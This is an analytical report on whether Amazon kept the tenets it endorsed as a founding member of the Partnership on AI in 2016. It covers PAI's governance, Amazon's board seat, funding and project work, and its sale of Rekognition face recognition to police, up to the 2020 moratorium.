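# Amazon and the Partnership on AI: what it promised in 2016 and what it did

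## What Amazon promised in 2016, and which promises can be checked

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit in which technology companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups (such as charities, unions and rights organisations) work out recommendations for developing and using artificial intelligence. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it on 28 September 2016. Reports from the time often count five founders because Google already owned DeepMind. Apple was still in talks that day and joined the leadership soon afterwards.

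PAI launched with eight short statements of principle, called tenets. Its members, including Amazon, say they believe in the tenets and endeavour to uphold them. How strongly this commits a company depends on the wording and on whether anyone checks that the company follows the tenets.

### The founding

The founders made some concrete promises in their press release, which survives as TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016). Each company would contribute money and research resources. PAI would publish research under an open licence and recommend best practices. Its board would have equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate members. PAI also did "not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies".

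Each founding company took one board seat, except that Google and DeepMind shared one. *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (Parloff, 2016) reported a board of ten, half from academia and nonprofits. When Apple joined, the board grew to six company members and six others. PAI's bylaws still require equal numbers from the two groups, but a 2022 change opened the company seats to firms other than the founders, as PAI announced in *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*.

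The founders pledged an undisclosed sum over several years, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. Amazon did pay, and Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* lists it among the companies whose multi-year grants first supported the organisation. The lobbying statement covers only the partnership itself, so Amazon's own lobbying on AI law would not breach it.

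The companies also had a defensive motive. Four weeks before the launch, the New York Times reported in *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* that people in the industry worried regulators would write rules for AI. They were therefore trying to design a "self-policing organization", though nobody could yet explain how it would work. Much of the article relies on unnamed people involved in the talks.

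Amazon explained its reasons in a short post that week. It described AI as one of the most important technologies it used on behalf of customers, since AI automated parts of the delivery network and ran the voice assistant Alexa. Amazon expected AI to improve "convenience, low prices, and selection", and wanted to help ensure that the technology "benefits as many people as possible". In a prepared statement that Parloff quoted, Ralf Herbrich, then Amazon's director of machine learning and its first representative on PAI's board, said the partnership would bring the best people into the conversation "to improve customer trust and benefit society". Amazon reused the start of that statement in its post but did not mention the tenets there.

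### The eight tenets

Partnership on AI's *Tenets* has the full official text. In plainer words, with some of the operative verbs left as they stand, PAI's members declare that:

1. They "will seek to ensure" that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible.
2. They will educate and listen to the public, ask for feedback on PAI's focus, report on its work and address questions.
3. They "are committed to" research and discussion, carried on in the open, about what AI means for ethics, society, the economy and the law.
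4. They "believe" that AI research and development must engage with a broad range of stakeholders (people and groups with an interest in the outcome) and be accountable to them.
5. They will engage with the business community and give it representation, so that the concerns of particular industries get a hearing.
6. They "will work to" maximise AI's benefits and address its challenges in five ways:
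   - working to protect people's privacy and security;
   - striving to understand and respect the interests of everyone whom AI may affect;
   - working to keep AI researchers and engineers socially responsible and alert to the effects of their work;
   - ensuring that AI is robust, reliable and trustworthy, and operates within secure limits;
   - opposing AI that would violate "international conventions or human rights", and favouring safeguards and harmless technology.
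7. They "believe" that people should be able to understand and interpret how AI systems operate, so that the technology can be explained.
8. They "strive to create" a culture in which AI scientists and engineers cooperate, trust one another and work openly.

The human rights promise in the sixth tenet depends on a phrase that differs between sources. Statt, in *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI*, quoted it on launch day as "international conventions on human rights", but the later official page has "or" instead of "on". PAI almost certainly did not rewrite the tenet, because the original website, which a blog copied in October 2016 as Partnership on AI's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), already had "or". The launch-time copy in BetaNews' *Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft create Partnership on AI* and the sentence Xconomy quoted that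 week also have "or". Statt's article probably copied the tenets loosely, since it also numbers the third tenet as the second and swaps two words in the eighth. However, a correction to the website within hours of the launch would also explain the differences.

The difference between "on" and "or" is large. With "on", members would oppose only those uses of AI that breach human rights treaties. States sign treaties, so a company could reply that its customer had broken none. With "or", members would oppose a use that violates any international convention, including those on war and weapons, and also one that violates human rights even where no treaty applies. The "or" wording covers more uses, so it is easier to break. It doesn't say who decides whether a use violates a right, and "opposing" could mean anything from refusing a sale to signing a statement.

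PAI later changed the line above the tenets. In 2016 it read "The Partnership on AI shares the following tenets", and a copy of the site shows the same wording in April 2017 (Partnership on AI, 2017). The later version is "Our members believe in and endeavor to uphold the following tenets". So in 2016 the line attributed the tenets to the body Amazon had co-founded, and it didn't commit each member to trying to uphold them until at least six months later. Amazon has stayed a member under the stronger wording. In its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), PAI thanks Amazon as a partner and still refers to "the tenets that guide us", though the current Partnership on AI *About Us* page instead lists justice, trust, respect and compassion as its values.

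Even the stronger line is weak, because to seek, strive or endeavour is to promise only effort, and a company can honestly try to do something and fail. The promise is also qualified twice, since a member endeavours to uphold a tenet under which it will seek to ensure a result. The fourth and seventh tenets only declare beliefs and promise no action. The firmest words in the text are "ensuring" and "opposing", both in the sixth tenet, but they are still qualified by "will work to".

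The tenets are worth reading closely because the founders chose the words with some care. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, PAI's first co-chair with Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, told Xconomy that during the drafting he sensed "some legal review" at other companies of what the words implied for business. He added that nobody felt the final text was a compromise. Horvitz did not name the companies, so his remark is not evidence about Amazon in particular.

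### Who checks

Nobody enforces the tenets, as far as PAI's public documents show. On launch day Horvitz, Suleyman and the other representatives told reporters that the group was in no way a regulatory body. "We're really not here to serve those kinds of functions," Suleyman said, as Statt reported. Statt noted that the sixth tenet seemed to cover surveillance, yet PAI had no evident way to stop a member from contributing to AI-based policing. Guruduth Banavar, an IBM vice president, acknowledged in an NPR report, WRVO's *Tech Giants Team Up To Tackle The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), that PAI's work would not stop rogue uses of AI. Suleyman wrote on launch day, in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), of building new models of "accountability", but described no mechanism for it.

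PAI has not published one since. Its governance page states that the board must approve every new partner and that companies then pay an annual contribution. The page describes no duty to report on the tenets, no audit and no penalty for breaking them. PAI's complaints policy, *PAI Community Guidelines and Anti Harassment Policy* (2019), deals with harassment at its events and in its online communities. A customer or worker who thinks Amazon has breached a tenet has no published way to complain. Partners need not adopt PAI's detailed recommendations either. Partnership on AI's *How We Work* refers only to the "potential for recommendations to be adopted by Partners" and offers voluntary pilots. Private membership agreements might contain stricter terms, but outsiders could not invoke them.

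A stricter model existed, so this was a choice. The New York Times, citing an unnamed source, reported that the founders had modelled PAI on the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and nongovernmental organisations work on free expression and privacy. Independent assessors examine the initiative's member companies every two to three years. The fourth round covered eleven companies and ended in a public report in October 2023, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The assessments also allow the different groups of members to share non-public information, according to the initiative's assessment guide (Global Network Initiative, 2025). If the newspaper's source was right, the founders adopted the initiative's mixed membership but not its independent assessments.

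PAI has recently moved some way towards measurement. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya compared 13 providers of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) for a PAI report, which AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) summarised. They used more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to examine practices such as sharing usage information and reporting incidents. The comparison is a check on documentation and covers only a small part of the tenets.

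In July, Partnership on AI (2026), which by then had more than 150 partners, announced a "Progress Hub" where organisations can record what they are doing about responsible AI. Contributions are by invitation, and the public gets access in spring 2027. "The responsible AI field does not lack principles," said PAI's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay. "What it lacks is proof". PAI's *Progress Through Partnership* makes the same point about the organisation's second decade, saying the work needs "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept". Outsiders therefore have to assemble the evidence for the first decade from other sources.

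Amazon's part in PAI's discussions is hard to see. The founders promised in 2016 to make public much of PAI's "discussions, meetings, results, and guidance", but its quarterly programme meetings are for partners only.

### Which tenets conduct can contradict

A company's conduct can contradict five of the promises, even though their verbs are soft. Three are parts of the sixth tenet: privacy and security, robust and reliable technology, and opposition to uses that violate conventions or rights. The other two are the beliefs in accountability and in understandable systems. Nobody can inspect a company's beliefs, but a company would contradict its stated ones if it refused outside scrutiny or published nothing on how its systems work.

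The second and third tenets, on listening to the public and on open research, are harder to check. In the second, "our focus" and "our work" refer to PAI, so the fairest evidence is how far Amazon took part in PAI's work and whether it answered questions from outside.

The remaining promises are too vague to break. The fifth tenet asks for business representation, which an organisation founded by large companies could hardly fail to provide. The eighth tenet and the part of the sixth about socially responsible researchers describe a culture, but give no way to tell whether it is missing. An organisation could be "striving to understand and respect" everyone's interests and still override any of them after considering them.

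The first tenet, on benefiting "as many people as possible", can't be checked because it includes no number, no date and no way to weigh one group's gains against another's losses. Amazon's 2016 post gave examples of benefit, such as Alexa playing music and ordering pizza, and automation helping to run the delivery network. If that automation also cost some warehouse workers their jobs, counting satisfied customers or lost jobs wouldn't show whether Amazon had kept the tenet. The privacy promise is easier to check. If a company tells customers it collects their data for one purpose and then uses the data for another, that counts against the promise on any reading of "working to protect".

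This report uses four verdicts. Amazon *kept* a promise if it did something the tenet asks for that it could have chosen not to do, and there is no serious evidence against it. It *partly kept* a promise if it acted late or narrowly, or if some of its conduct fits the tenet and some does not. It *contradicted* a promise if it knowingly did what the tenet rules out, or carried on after others had shown it the problem. A single mistake is not enough, because the tenets promise effort. *Cannot be judged* covers tenets like the first and cases with too little public evidence.

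Amazon's conduct can fit a tenet without having resulted from it. Amazon has commercial reasons to protect its customers' data, and Herbrich himself put "customer trust" first. Membership may also have changed little. When the digital rights group Access Now resigned from PAI in October 2020, after about a year, it wrote that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Access Now had reason to be disappointed, because it wanted outright bans on technologies such as face recognition for mass surveillance, which PAI was never likely to endorse. But its judgement also drew on its experience as a member.

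Timing also matters. If Amazon changed a practice just after a lawsuit, a new law or a public campaign, that pressure is a more likely cause than a principle, although the company may have been preparing the change for months. The best evidence that a principle influenced Amazon would be a change that cost it money when nobody outside was forcing it to act.

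## How much Amazon has taken part since 2016

A company can belong to PAI, give it money and a director, lend staff to its projects, or adopt its guidelines. Each is a stronger sign of participation than the one before, because a company can pay its annual contribution without changing what it does, but adopting a guideline requires a change. Amazon clearly belongs, pays and has supplied directors. There is little public evidence that it has worked on projects and almost none that it has adopted guidelines. There is more such evidence for Google, Meta and Microsoft.

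### Membership and the board seat

Amazon has remained on Partnership on AI's list of partners, most recently in the *Annual Report 2025*, but this is weak evidence of effort, since a partner can stay on the list without sending anyone to a meeting.

Ralf Herbrich was the first to hold Amazon's seat on PAI's board, and PAI's tax filings for 2017 and 2018 name him as a director. Prem Natarajan, a vice president in Amazon's Alexa unit, then took over the seat, according to PAI's *Welcoming New PAI Board Members*. In January 2024 PAI announced that Rohit Prasad had joined the board. Prasad was Amazon's head scientist for artificial general intelligence and led the team building its largest language models, so Amazon had sent someone who could change how it developed AI. He said he wanted to "help lay the groundwork for responsible AI development" worldwide.

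Amazon may not always have had a director on PAI's board. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, which draws on the tax filings, lists no director from Amazon for 2019 or 2022. The 2019 list is probably incomplete, because it also omits Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), who is listed for the years before and after. The 2022 list suggests a gap more strongly, because it has six directors from outside the companies but only five from companies, and Amazon is the only founding company without one. Either Amazon's seat was empty that year or PAI left a name off the form.

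Partnership on AI's *Form 990* (2026), its tax return for 2024, reports that Prasad spent an average of one hour a week on board work, unpaid. Directors approve PAI's overall research plan and strategy, but they don't decide what individual projects conclude.

It is unclear who, if anyone, represents Amazon now. Prasad was due to leave the company at the end of 2025, according to Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025). Partnership on AI's *Our Team* page still lists him as Amazon's director, but the page is out of date, since it also lists three directors whose terms ended in August 2025. Natarajan is on the board again and became a vice-chair in 2026, but he now works for the bank Capital One and has represented it since 2024. Partnership on AI's announcement of its 2026 leadership mentions nobody from Amazon, though it covers only the chair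 and vice-chairs.

When the directors from Google DeepMind and IBM stepped down in August 2025, the Partnership on AI named their successors in the same announcement. Its *Announcements* page lists no further board appointment between then and early February 2026, a month after Prasad's planned departure. Amazon may have named someone since. The 2022 bylaws no longer reserve seats for the founders, so Amazon may also have lost its seat without choosing to.

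### Money

The amount Amazon has given the Partnership on AI (PAI) is not public. PAI's funding page gives no amounts for the founders' early grants or the yearly contributions. Its tax return for 2024 lists $8.4 million in contributions but does not identify the donors.

The return does show that PAI depends on a few large donors. American charities must report how much they received from donors who each supplied more than 2% of their total support over five years. For PAI in 2020–24, that threshold was about $700,000. Of the $33.3 million PAI received in contributions over the period, $15.0 million was the amount these donors gave above the threshold. Amazon may be one of them, but the money could also have come from other founders or private foundations.

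Companies supplied 53% of PAI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy the other 47%, according to the annual report. Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* put the corporate share at 80% a year earlier, but that figure may be a mistake because the report gives the same three percentages, 80, 14 and 6, for the sources of PAI's income and for its spending. Either way, money is weak evidence of commitment from a company of Amazon's size, which could easily have paid all of the $8.4 million PAI spent in 2024.

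### Project work and adoption

PAI publishes its list of members but rarely discloses which of them contributed to a given paper, as VentureBeat (2020) noted. When VentureBeat asked which companies had taken part in PAI's work on fairness and transparency, Terah Lyons, then its executive director, declined to name them.

One Amazon employee, Sandra Topic of the company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, was named among the 18 members of a committee on AI and philanthropy that PAI set up in 2024. The committee guides foundations and charities on using AI and has no bearing on how Amazon designs or sells its own systems.

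Amazon Web Services also backed the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that spots faked video. PAI helped oversee the contest from 2019. Lyons cited it as a sign that companies were changing through their work with PAI, but her examples were Facebook and Microsoft. Backing a contest is useful but doesn't require a company to change its own products.

The best test of adoption is the Synthetic Media Framework, PAI's 2023 guidelines for making and sharing AI-generated images, audio and video. Organisations that signed up as supporters had to write a case study of how they had applied it. PAI published 16 in 2024, including Meta's, Microsoft's, OpenAI's and TikTok's. Google and two nonprofits, Meedan and Code for Africa, contributed the final round in 2025. According to PAI's annual report, 18 supporting organisations submitted a case study. Amazon did not submit one,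 so it almost certainly never signed up, even though it sells models that generate images and video.

There is less evidence about Amazon's involvement in PAI's other guidelines. ABOUT ML is PAI's project on documenting what an AI system is for and how its developers built it. Three organisations tried it out in published pilots: a United Nations humanitarian office and two software companies, Intuit and Biologit. PAI's ten-year timeline lists no authors or adopters for its 2023 guidance on releasing foundation models safely. Amazon may have helped with either project.

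The PAI guidance closest to Amazon's business is on data enrichment, the human work of labelling data and checking what AI systems produce. PAI published recommendations in 2021 on treating these workers responsibly, and Google DeepMind adopted them in 2022. In 2024, PAI released draft guidance for companies on dealing with the vendors that supply this labour. Amazon runs Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where companies hire people for small tasks of this kind. If Amazon had applied the 2021 recommendations there, it could have improved conditions for people working on many other companies' projects. The timeline lists DeepMind's adoption of the recommendations but does not mention Mechanical Turk.

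| Company | Synthetic media case study | Other public links to PAI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Google and DeepMind | Yes, 2025 | DeepMind adopted the data enrichment recommendations; Google.org had a seat on the philanthropy committee |
| Meta | Yes, 2024 | Took part in the deepfake challenge; cited PAI's advice on publishing research when it released its OPT-175B language model |
| Microsoft | Yes, 2024 | Took part in the deepfake challenge; its subsidiary GitHub worked with PAI on a 2024 workshop about open models |
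| Amazon | No | Backed the deepfake challenge; had a seat on the philanthropy committee |

The comparison is unflattering to Amazon, but parts of it rest on what PAI chose to publicise. PAI's anniversary timeline, which covers only highlights, lists DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others as users of its guidance, and Amazon only as a founder. It also mentions IBM only as a founder and omits Apple, although Apple's Jerremy Holland sat on the board from the early years and later chaired it. A company can therefore do a good deal for PAI without appearing in the timeline. It can also follow a guideline without announcing it, or follow a similar one from somewhere else.

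Still, the lack of any mention of Amazon is some evidence that it has taken little part. PAI wants to show that its guidance changes what companies do, and a founder as large as Amazon would make a good example. The missing case study is stronger evidence than the timeline, because every supporter of the framework had to submit one. However, the framework is only one set of guidelines, and partners were free not to support it.

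### How Amazon uses its membership

Amazon cites PAI when it describes how it helps govern AI. Its page on responsible AI says that through bodies such as PAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced models, "we actively drive AI safety research and shape technical standards". The page doesn't name any PAI project Amazon contributed to or any PAI guideline it follows, and it doesn't mention the tenets. Amazon says that eight priorities of its own guide its approach, including fairness, privacy, safety and transparency.

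"Actively drive" is a strong claim for a company with so little visible project work. The sentence covers both PAI and the Frontier Model Forum, so Amazon may mean mainly the Forum, or it may mean unpublished work inside PAI. A short endorsement on PAI's home page, credited to Amazon without a person's name, is more modest. It praises PAI as "a convener" that can bring industry, civil society and academia together for debate. That fits the public evidence better, because Amazon has certainly helped to pay for the meetings.

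### Does PAI serve its corporate members?

Some critics think that even much greater participation in PAI by Amazon would prove little. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, a PAI member, made this case in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). Ochigame argued that technology companies can accept voluntary principles and mild laws that require technical adjustments, but not laws that ban or sharply restrict a product. In Ochigame's view, companies promote "ethical AI" and so keep the discussion on the options they can accept. Ochigame wrote that PAI's policy recommendations "aligned consistently with the corporate agenda".

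The main example was a California law that replaced cash bail and expanded the use of risk assessment tools, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In November 2018 PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement for the state's Judicial Council, writing that "there is room to impact this legislation". Ochigame and colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not use the tools at all, but PAI's draft set out minimum requirements for using them responsibly. One of Ochigame's colleagues complained in an email that no nonprofit "has any power in PAI". Joichi Ito, then the lab's director, told a financier privately that PAI would "water down" the lab's objections.

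The emails are good evidence of how PAI's academic members felt. The example is weaker evidence that PAI was protecting its corporate members, because none of the big companies sold these tools, as Ochigame acknowledged. Ochigame argued that this made it easy for PAI to make concessions. PAI did make a concession in the final statement, adding that, in the view of many experts, a court can never justly detain someone on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. In 2020 PAI went further and argued in a paper against the use of PATTERN, a risk assessment tool that the federal Bureau of Prisons was using to help decide whom to release early during the pandemic.

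The example also bears on the founders' 2016 statement that PAI did not intend to lobby. PAI maintained that it only served as a resource for policymakers. Ochigame accepted that PAI's work might not meet the legal definition of lobbying, but argued that it had clearly tried to influence a law.

According to Ochigame, Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, one of PAI's founders, discussed in a January 2019 meeting how the promotion of AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing", although both said they had begun with better intentions. Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

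Access Now made a related complaint in its resignation letter of October 2020, writing that there was "an increasingly smaller role for civil society to play within PAI". It also doubted that PAI had changed any company's attitude. More than half of the members were by then nonprofit, civic or rights groups, but Access Now argued that companies were under no pressure to consult them or to respond. It also objected that PAI, which had just published an explanatory paper on face recognition, would not take a position on whether anyone should use the technology.

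Lyons replied that changing an industry takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She said it was already seeing results in some "incremental choices" its corporate members had made. On face recognition, she said PAI decided case by case where it could be most useful, and that helping its members argue from good evidence was itself a service. The reply was reasonable for a young organisation, but outsiders couldn't check most of it because Lyons would not say which companies had made which changes.

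PAI's other defence is its structure. It treats the companies' main contributions as general support, so a company cannot pay for a particular study or attach conditions to it. Half the directors come from outside business, and the board has no say in project findings. In 2025 PAI added a council of outside researchers to advise it on keeping its work independent and rigorous.

These rules make it hard for Amazon or anyone else to dictate a result. They do less to limit companies' influence over the choice of subjects, since the board approves the research plan and a company that dislikes the direction can stop paying. In 2020, the week after a congressional report called Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google monopolies, VentureBeat asked Lyons about the concentration of power in large technology companies. Lyons said PAI had produced no research on it and had no committee working on it. PAI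 did have a new project on sharing AI's economic gains more widely, a related but safer subject. None of this shows that Amazon pressured PAI, and neither Ochigame nor Access Now accused it of doing so.

Later membership lists partly support the critics. VentureBeat named Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation as members in 2020, and none of them is on PAI's lists for 2024 or 2025. They may have left for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of staff time. The ACLU, which has campaigned for bans on face recognition, has stayed, and one of its lawyers, Esha Bhandari, joined the board in 2024.

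## Testing the human rights promise: face recognition sold to police

Amazon began selling Rekognition, its cloud service for analysing images, in November 2016, two months after it helped to found PAI. The service's most disputed feature compares faces. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score is above a confidence threshold, which the customer can change, the software reports a match. A police force can use it to compare a suspect's photograph with thousands of arrest photographs.

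The people with the most to lose from police face recognition are not Amazon's customers. This makes it a hard test of the sixth tenet's promises on human rights and affected people, and of the belief in accountability stated in the fourth.

### Selling to police

The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was an early customer. In February 2017 it warned Amazon that the "ACLU might consider this the government getting in bed with big data", according to a timeline in the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*. Four months later Amazon and the sheriff's office wrote a blog post together on how to find people in arrest photographs. The ACLU lawyer Guliani (2019) told a House committee that the office later searched a database of more than 300,000 such photographs, including over alleged shoplifting of goods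 worth less than $15.

In May 2018 about 40 organisations, including Human Rights Watch, wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, demanding that the company stop providing Rekognition to governments. Their letter drew on public records that the ACLU had obtained. Amazon had offered government customers free consulting, asked for feedback on new features for police and signed a secrecy agreement with one prominent law enforcement customer. It had advertised a person-tracking feature that "makes investigation and monitoring of individuals easy and accurate", and had promoted Rekognition for use with police body cameras. The groups complained that Amazon placed no meaningful restrictions on how governments used it.

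Some of the signatories knew Amazon through PAI. One was the ACLU of Massachusetts, whose director, Carol Rose, sat on PAI's board that year alongside Amazon's Ralf Herbrich.

Pressure on Amazon grew in June. Campaigners delivered a petition with more than 150,000 signatures, and 19 investor groups wrote to Bezos about the risk to the share price. Gray (2018), in *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement*, reported that employees also asked Bezos to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement, writing that they "refuse to contribute to tools that violate human rights". Detrick (2018), in *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition*, reported that Orlando's police department, one of two in an Amazon pilot programme, let its contract lapse.

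Amazon kept selling Rekognition, and that same summer its staff met officials of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports immigrants, and discussed the product, according to emails later obtained by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The meeting doesn't prove that ICE bought Rekognition, but it shows that Amazon was still looking for government customers after the coalition had named immigrants among the people most at risk.

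Members of Congress asked about all of this for two years. In a letter to Bezos, the Office of Rep. Jimmy Gomez (2020) listed 11 requests, with their dates, that had "largely gone ignored or woefully unaddressed". Gomez wanted to know which agencies used Rekognition, whether Amazon audited police use, how it enforced its own terms and whether it was marketing the product to ICE. He also mentioned hearings and in-person meetings, so Amazon had not refused to talk. Gomez had a personal grievance too, as one of the 28 members of Congress whom Rekognition had wrongly matched in the ACLU's test. But several of his questions were factual and easy to answer, such as whether Amazon audited police use. A company that believes in accountability to the people its technology affects could at least have answered those, so Amazon did poorly by the fourth tenet on Rekognition.

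Amazon also objected to letting its shareholders vote on two proposals, one to end government sales and one to study the human rights effects. Guliani told the committee that the objections failed. Shareholders voted both proposals down in May 2019.

### The ACLU test

The ACLU ran its test in July 2018, at a cost of $12.33. It built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs and used Rekognition, on its default settings, to search it for the face of every member of the House and Senate. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*).

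Rekognition compared each of the 535 members with all 25,000 photographs, making about 13.4 million comparisons. The 28 errors amount to roughly two per million comparisons, but because each search involved 25,000 comparisons, about 5% of the members were falsely matched. Searching a larger database produces more false matches. At the same rate per comparison, one search of Washington County's 300,000 photographs would give an average of 0.6 false matches for somebody who wasn't in the database.

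Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. About 11 of some 107 members of colour (10%) were falsely matched, compared with about 17 of 428 white members (4%). If race made no difference, a share that high would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

The test can't show why this happened. Rekognition may have been less accurate on darker skin. Or the arrest photographs may have included a disproportionate number of people of colour, which Guliani thought was likely in such databases generally. A Black congressman would then have had more potential lookalikes than a white one. An innocent person stopped by the police is no better off if the second explanation is correct.

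Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong threshold. The default of 80% was good for many general purposes but "not the right setting for public safety use cases", it wrote in a post excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). It recommended 99% for those cases. According to the ACLU, Amazon had said a day earlier that it guided police to use 95%. The 2017 post that Amazon wrote with the sheriff's office had used 85% for the same task the ACLU tested.

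The reply does show that the ACLU's 5% is not the error rate to expect from a police force that uses a 99% threshold, which would get far fewer false matches and miss more true ones. But Amazon did not explain there why it sold police a product set to 80% if it thought that setting unsuitable for them. Gomez asked about this three times in 2019 and was still asking in June 2020. Amazon could easily have fixed a higher threshold for police customers. Leaving the choice to them after July 2018 counts more against its promise to make AI reliable than against its promise on human rights, because a bad default makes a violation more likely but is not itself a violation.

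### The 2019 audit

In January 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published an audit of a different Rekognition feature, which guesses whether a face is male or female. They ran it on photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. VentureBeat reported that Rekognition mistook women for men 19% of the time and darker-skinned women for men 31% of the time, compared with 1.5% of the time for darker-skinned women with Microsoft's product. Rekognition's error rate was about 7% for lighter-skinned women, about 1% for darker-skinned men and zero for lighter-skinned men.

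Amazon called the paper "misleading" and said it drew "false conclusions", in a post excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*. It mainly objected that Raji and Buolamwini had tested facial analysis, which classifies a single face, and used it as a proxy for facial recognition, which compares two. AWS added that they had used a version that predated significant improvements in November 2018. AWS tested the new version on 12,000 images, of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

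The distinction is real, and in *Note to Press* (2019) the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, criticised journalists for missing it. A 31% error rate in classifying people's sex doesn't show how often Rekognition would match the wrong person. Still, Amazon sold both features under one name, and such uneven errors in one were a good reason to check the other. One of Gomez's unanswered questions was whether Rekognition had been trained mostly on photographs of white people.

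In an open letter that spring, dozens of AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, defended the audit's methods, argued that bias in facial analysis matters in its own right and called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police.

PAI's eighth tenet calls for cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists, and Buolamwini worked at the MIT Media Lab, a PAI member. Amazon could dispute a paper without breaching the tenet, and its points about the version and the task were proper scientific criticism. It also published a result of its own, but it was less open with the evidence. Gomez had asked in November 2018 for Amazon's internal tests of accuracy and bias by race, gender, skin tone and age, and 19 months later still listed the request as outstanding. The tenet is too vague for one dispute to violate it, but Amazon put more effort into discrediting the audit than into letting others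 check its reply.

### What PAI did

In February 2020, PAI published *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems*, a paper that grew out of workshops it held with its partners and other experts between September 2019 and January 2020. The paper explains how the systems work and lists questions for policymakers to ask about them, according to Partnership on AI's *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020). The paper also distinguishes facial recognition from the analysis of facial characteristics, as Amazon had done a year earlier, but this distinction is ordinary technical usage and is not evidence that Amazon influenced the wording.

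PAI took no position on whether police should use the technology. In the same press release, two partners voiced stronger concerns about face recognition in general. Amnesty International called it "one of the key human rights threats of our technological age" and asked governments and companies to address the risks. Access Now, which resigned from PAI eight months later, wanted "red lines" for areas where nobody should develop or deploy it, but did not name any such areas.

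With Amazon and the ACLU both on its board, PAI was perhaps never going to agree on a ban. Nothing public shows whether Amazon argued against one there. Although PAI had brought together a leading seller of police face recognition and several of its main opponents, it produced a glossary and a list of questions, which contained no request for Amazon to change anything.

### The moratorium

On 10 June 2020 Amazon announced that it would suspend police use of Rekognition's face recognition for a year. Fortune (2020) reported that Amazon hoped this "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". Protests over the police killing of George Floyd were then at their height, and IBM had left the face recognition business days earlier. In May 2021 Amazon extended the suspension "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition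 software* (2021). The Associated Press noted that Amazon gave no reason.

Pressure is the obvious explanation for why Amazon began the moratorium. The company had resisted the ACLU, its own staff and some of its investors for two years, then gave in within two weeks of Floyd's death. Its decision to extend the moratorium is harder to explain by pressure alone. Congress had not passed the rules Amazon was waiting for, so Amazon could have let the one-year moratorium end and resumed sales to police. The moratorium was still in AWS's service terms in May 2026, almost six years after it began.

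This is the best evidence in Amazon's favour on Rekognition, though Amazon probably gave up little. A service that runs 13 million comparisons for $12.33 can't have earned much from sheriffs' offices, and lifting the moratorium would have revived the campaign against it. Amazon told shareholders in 2022 that it had been "consistent and proactive" in dealing with possible misuse since it launched Rekognition. The threshold changes in July 2018 alone make "consistent" hard to accept. Amazon *partly kept* its human rights promise on police use, because it acted voluntarily but late.

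### What the moratorium leaves out

The moratorium covers only the use of Rekognition's face comparison feature by "police departments" in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing persons. It does not cover Rekognition's other features or the face recognition in Amazon's Ring cameras.

Gomez asked within a week whether the moratorium applied to federal bodies such as ICE. The current terms suggest that it doesn't apply to all of them. Alongside the moratorium, AWS sets rules for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must make any decision that could affect someone's civil liberties, the agency must tell the public how it uses the system, and it may not keep a specific person under sustained surveillance without independent review, except in emergencies. These safeguards are sensible, but they would have little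 purpose if the moratorium already stopped every such agency. AWS doesn't define "police department" in these terms, and the rules don't require the 99% threshold that Amazon has recommended since 2018.

In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. Neither the department nor Amazon would say whether it involved faces. An Amazon spokesperson told Computer Weekly that nothing in the disclosure indicated a violation of the moratorium. That may well be true, either because the project doesn't compare faces or because Amazon doesn't count the FBI as a police department. The department's 2025 inventory includes three FBI uses clearly labelled as face recognition. It doesn't connect Amazon to any of them, because it leaves nearly all the suppliers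 of the bureau's high-impact systems unnamed, as FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* reported.

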